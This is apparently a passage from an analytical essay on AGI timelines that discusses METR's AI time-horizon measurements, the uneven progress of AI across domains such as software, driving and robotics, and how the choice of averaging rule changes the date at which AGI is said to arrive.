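The last two rows are only illustrations. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 varied tasks of each length, with almost no marking errors, and nobody has such a test. The true figures could also be worse, because Astra's reported horizon fell from 12 hours at 50 per cent to 70 minutes at 80 per cent, a factor of ten instead of five. METR points out that some work isn't worth automating until the success rate exceeds 98 per cent. The same model could therefore be ready for day-long jobs if somebody checks the result, but only for very short ones if a mistake would be serious and hard to notice.

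Other analysts have tested how reliable these numbers are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but that the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

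### The gap between domains

METR has also applied the method outside its own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, and used separate data for Tesla's self-driving software:

| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
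| Operating a computer by looking at the screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

These figures are old, but the pattern matters more than the levels. A fifty-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so if horizons double every four months in both domains, the slower one stays a little under two years behind. METR found roughly this lag for computer use. The flood picture works well here because progress in one domain predicts progress in the other after a fixed delay.

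The rate of progress in software doesn't hold for driving. The length of software tasks AI can complete grows eightfold in a year if it doubles every four months, while Tesla's measure of reliability grew only about 1.5-fold. Because the two abilities improve at such different rates, the date when one passes the human level gives little information about when the other will.

Self-driving cars have also arrived piecemeal, with each new area, road type and kind of weather a separate step. Waymo, Google's sister company, has carried paying passengers without a driver in parts of Phoenix since 2020 and has expanded to other American cities. Someone in central Phoenix and someone in a snowbound village could correctly give different dates for the arrival of self-driving cars.

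Physical work in the home is further behind. METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee. The report gives no details of the test, so the figure is a rough indication at best. But even if the true figure were 2.3 times higher, it would still be far below the same model's time horizon in software.

AI abilities are also uneven within office work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgement in METR's latest update. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. In the other, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Yet models of the same generation can match skilled people at many programming tasks.

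In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice. At an 80 per cent success rate, he finds that time horizons estimated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's records of its own research work, and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Part of the difference probably arises because horizons are measured by how long tasks take people, and METR's professionals are new to each task, while a company's staff already know the project and finish faster. That is unlikely to explain a factor of 33, so real work is probably also harder for AI in ways that benchmarks miss. OpenAI's success rate also varies widely from one kind of research task to another.

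All these comparisons cover only a small part of what people do. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either.

### The date depends on the rule

If abilities arrive separately, somebody has to decide how to combine them before naming a date for AGI. Suppose a system has ten abilities, each scored as a percentage of the human level. Nine are above it and the tenth stands at 40 per cent. Scores stop at 100, so that brilliant arithmetic can't make up for clumsy hands. The average is

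(9 × 100 + 40) / 10 = 94 per cent

and the weakest ability is at 40 per cent. If the tenth gains ten points a year, the dates are:

| Rule for calling the system AGI | Score now | When it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 90% | 94% | Already passed |
| Average of at least 95% | 94% | In 1 year |
| Geometric mean of at least 95% | 91% | In 2 years |
| Every ability at 80% or more | 40% | In 4 years |
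| Every ability at 100% | 40% | In 6 years |

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which penalises a weak ability more than an ordinary average does. If the nine strong abilities were already at 100, the system's ordinary average passed 90 per cent four years ago, when the tenth score rose above zero. Two people who agree on every past and future score could still date the arrival of AGI ten years apart if they used different averages.

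New evidence also affects the rules differently. If the tenth ability gains only five points a year, a 95 per cent average takes two years instead of one, while full coverage takes twelve instead of six. If it stops improving, the average stays at 94 per cent and full coverage never comes. A forecast of full coverage therefore depends almost entirely on the slowest ability, which has little effect on a forecast based on the average.

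The psychometric scores for GPT-5 were calculated by averaging across abilities, and DeepMind's levels require competence at most tasks, so both allow some weak abilities. Both rules are conventions, and the better choice depends on what the AGI label is for. An average is reasonable for tracking overall progress, but an employer who wants to replace a whole job needs a system with every ability the job requires.

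### Jobs made of linked steps

Many jobs consist of steps that all have to go right. Suppose an AI has a 99 per cent chance of success at each of nine steps and a 40 per cent chance at a tenth. If the steps are independent, it completes the job 0.99⁹ × 0.4, or 37 per cent, of the time. Making the first nine steps perfect would raise this only to 40 per cent, while improving the tenth to 80 per cent would raise it to 73 per cent. This is why METR expects the speed of automation to depend largely on the last skills that AI acquires.

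The usual reply is that a system doesn't have to do everything itself. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an AI succeeds 99 per cent of the time on each of nine. If a person does the tenth just as reliably, the whole job succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If each step used to take an hour and the AI's steps now take almost no time, a ten-hour job takes one hour. That is a large economic change, and it arrives years before the AI can do every step. Tools can fill gaps too, as when a language model uses a calculator or a specialised vision program. Companies can also redesign the work, for instance by laying out a warehouse so that robots don't have to climb stairs.

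These remedies work best when the weak step is separate from the others. A person can easily sign a form that an AI has completed, but can't make a good judgement in the middle of a long negotiation without following the rest of it. METR warns that an AI that needs half as many interventions may not save half the labour, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take longer to fix.

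If abilities arrive one at a time, with human partners and tools covering the gaps, there may be no single date when human-level AI arrives. Historians could list when machines passed people at arithmetic, chess, Go and research mathematics, but none of those events was the arrival of human-level AI. The last ability might be something like fixing a leaking pipe in an old house, and few people would notice it as a turning point. By then the other abilities would be far past the human level, so the first system to match people at everything would never have been merely human-level overall.

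The strongest objection to this gradual picture is that reaching human level in one ability might unlock many others. A system that could learn any new job as quickly as a person would soon acquire most of the missing skills, many of them at about the same time. An AI that could do all AI research might have a similar effect by building better systems for every domain. METR mentions the argument that AGI would have an unlimited time horizon, so growth in time horizons must eventually become faster than exponential, but it has little data on when or how sharply this would happen.

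### Which gaps more compute has closed

Compute has produced its clearest gains in programming and mathematics. When Whitfill and colleagues held training methods nearly fixed, models with more compute completed longer software tasks. Reinforcement learning has added to these gains by using extra compute for extra practice. Epoch AI found that the faster progress since 2024 is mostly in these two domains and may not extend to work that is harder to check. But extra compute had this effect only with a new method. Since September 2024 the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year, while the best score among models without reasoning has risen only six.

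Computer use is catching up, apparently with help from both compute and better training. In the original OSWorld tests, inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75 per cent of the failures the designers examined, which is a narrow defect in perception rather than a lack of general intelligence. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored seven points higher than OpenAI's previous model, which took 75 minutes. Published results don't show how much of this improvement came from additional compute.

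Judgement has improved less, probably because it is harder to practise. No program can reliably grade a new research direction or an original evaluation, and it may take months to find out whether either was any good. A developer can still pay people to grade a model's attempts, or train another model to imitate their grades, but the model then learns from any errors in the grades. More compute allows more of this training but doesn't make the grades more accurate.

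Compute alone has not given models lasting memory either. GPT-5 scored no better than GPT-4 at storing what it had learned, despite two years of growth in computing power. Models seem to need a different design to learn permanently from experience.

Physical skills are the hardest case for the hardware argument. Moravec estimated in 1998 that 10,000 MIPS would be enough to pick out three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene. The RTX 4090 graphics card performs roughly 8,000 times as many operations a second. Robots do now pick objects out of bins in warehouses, so he was right about that task. But although the computing power he estimated for a brain has been affordable for years, nobody sells a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and reliably cook dinner.

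A shortage of data is a likely reason. The web contains trillions of words but very little about how hard a hand should grip a wet glass. Robots have to gather that experience in real time, and they wear out. Developers can use compute to simulate the practice instead, which has worked well for walking, where the physics is fairly simple. The soft, slippery and breakable things common in kitchens are much harder to simulate accurately.
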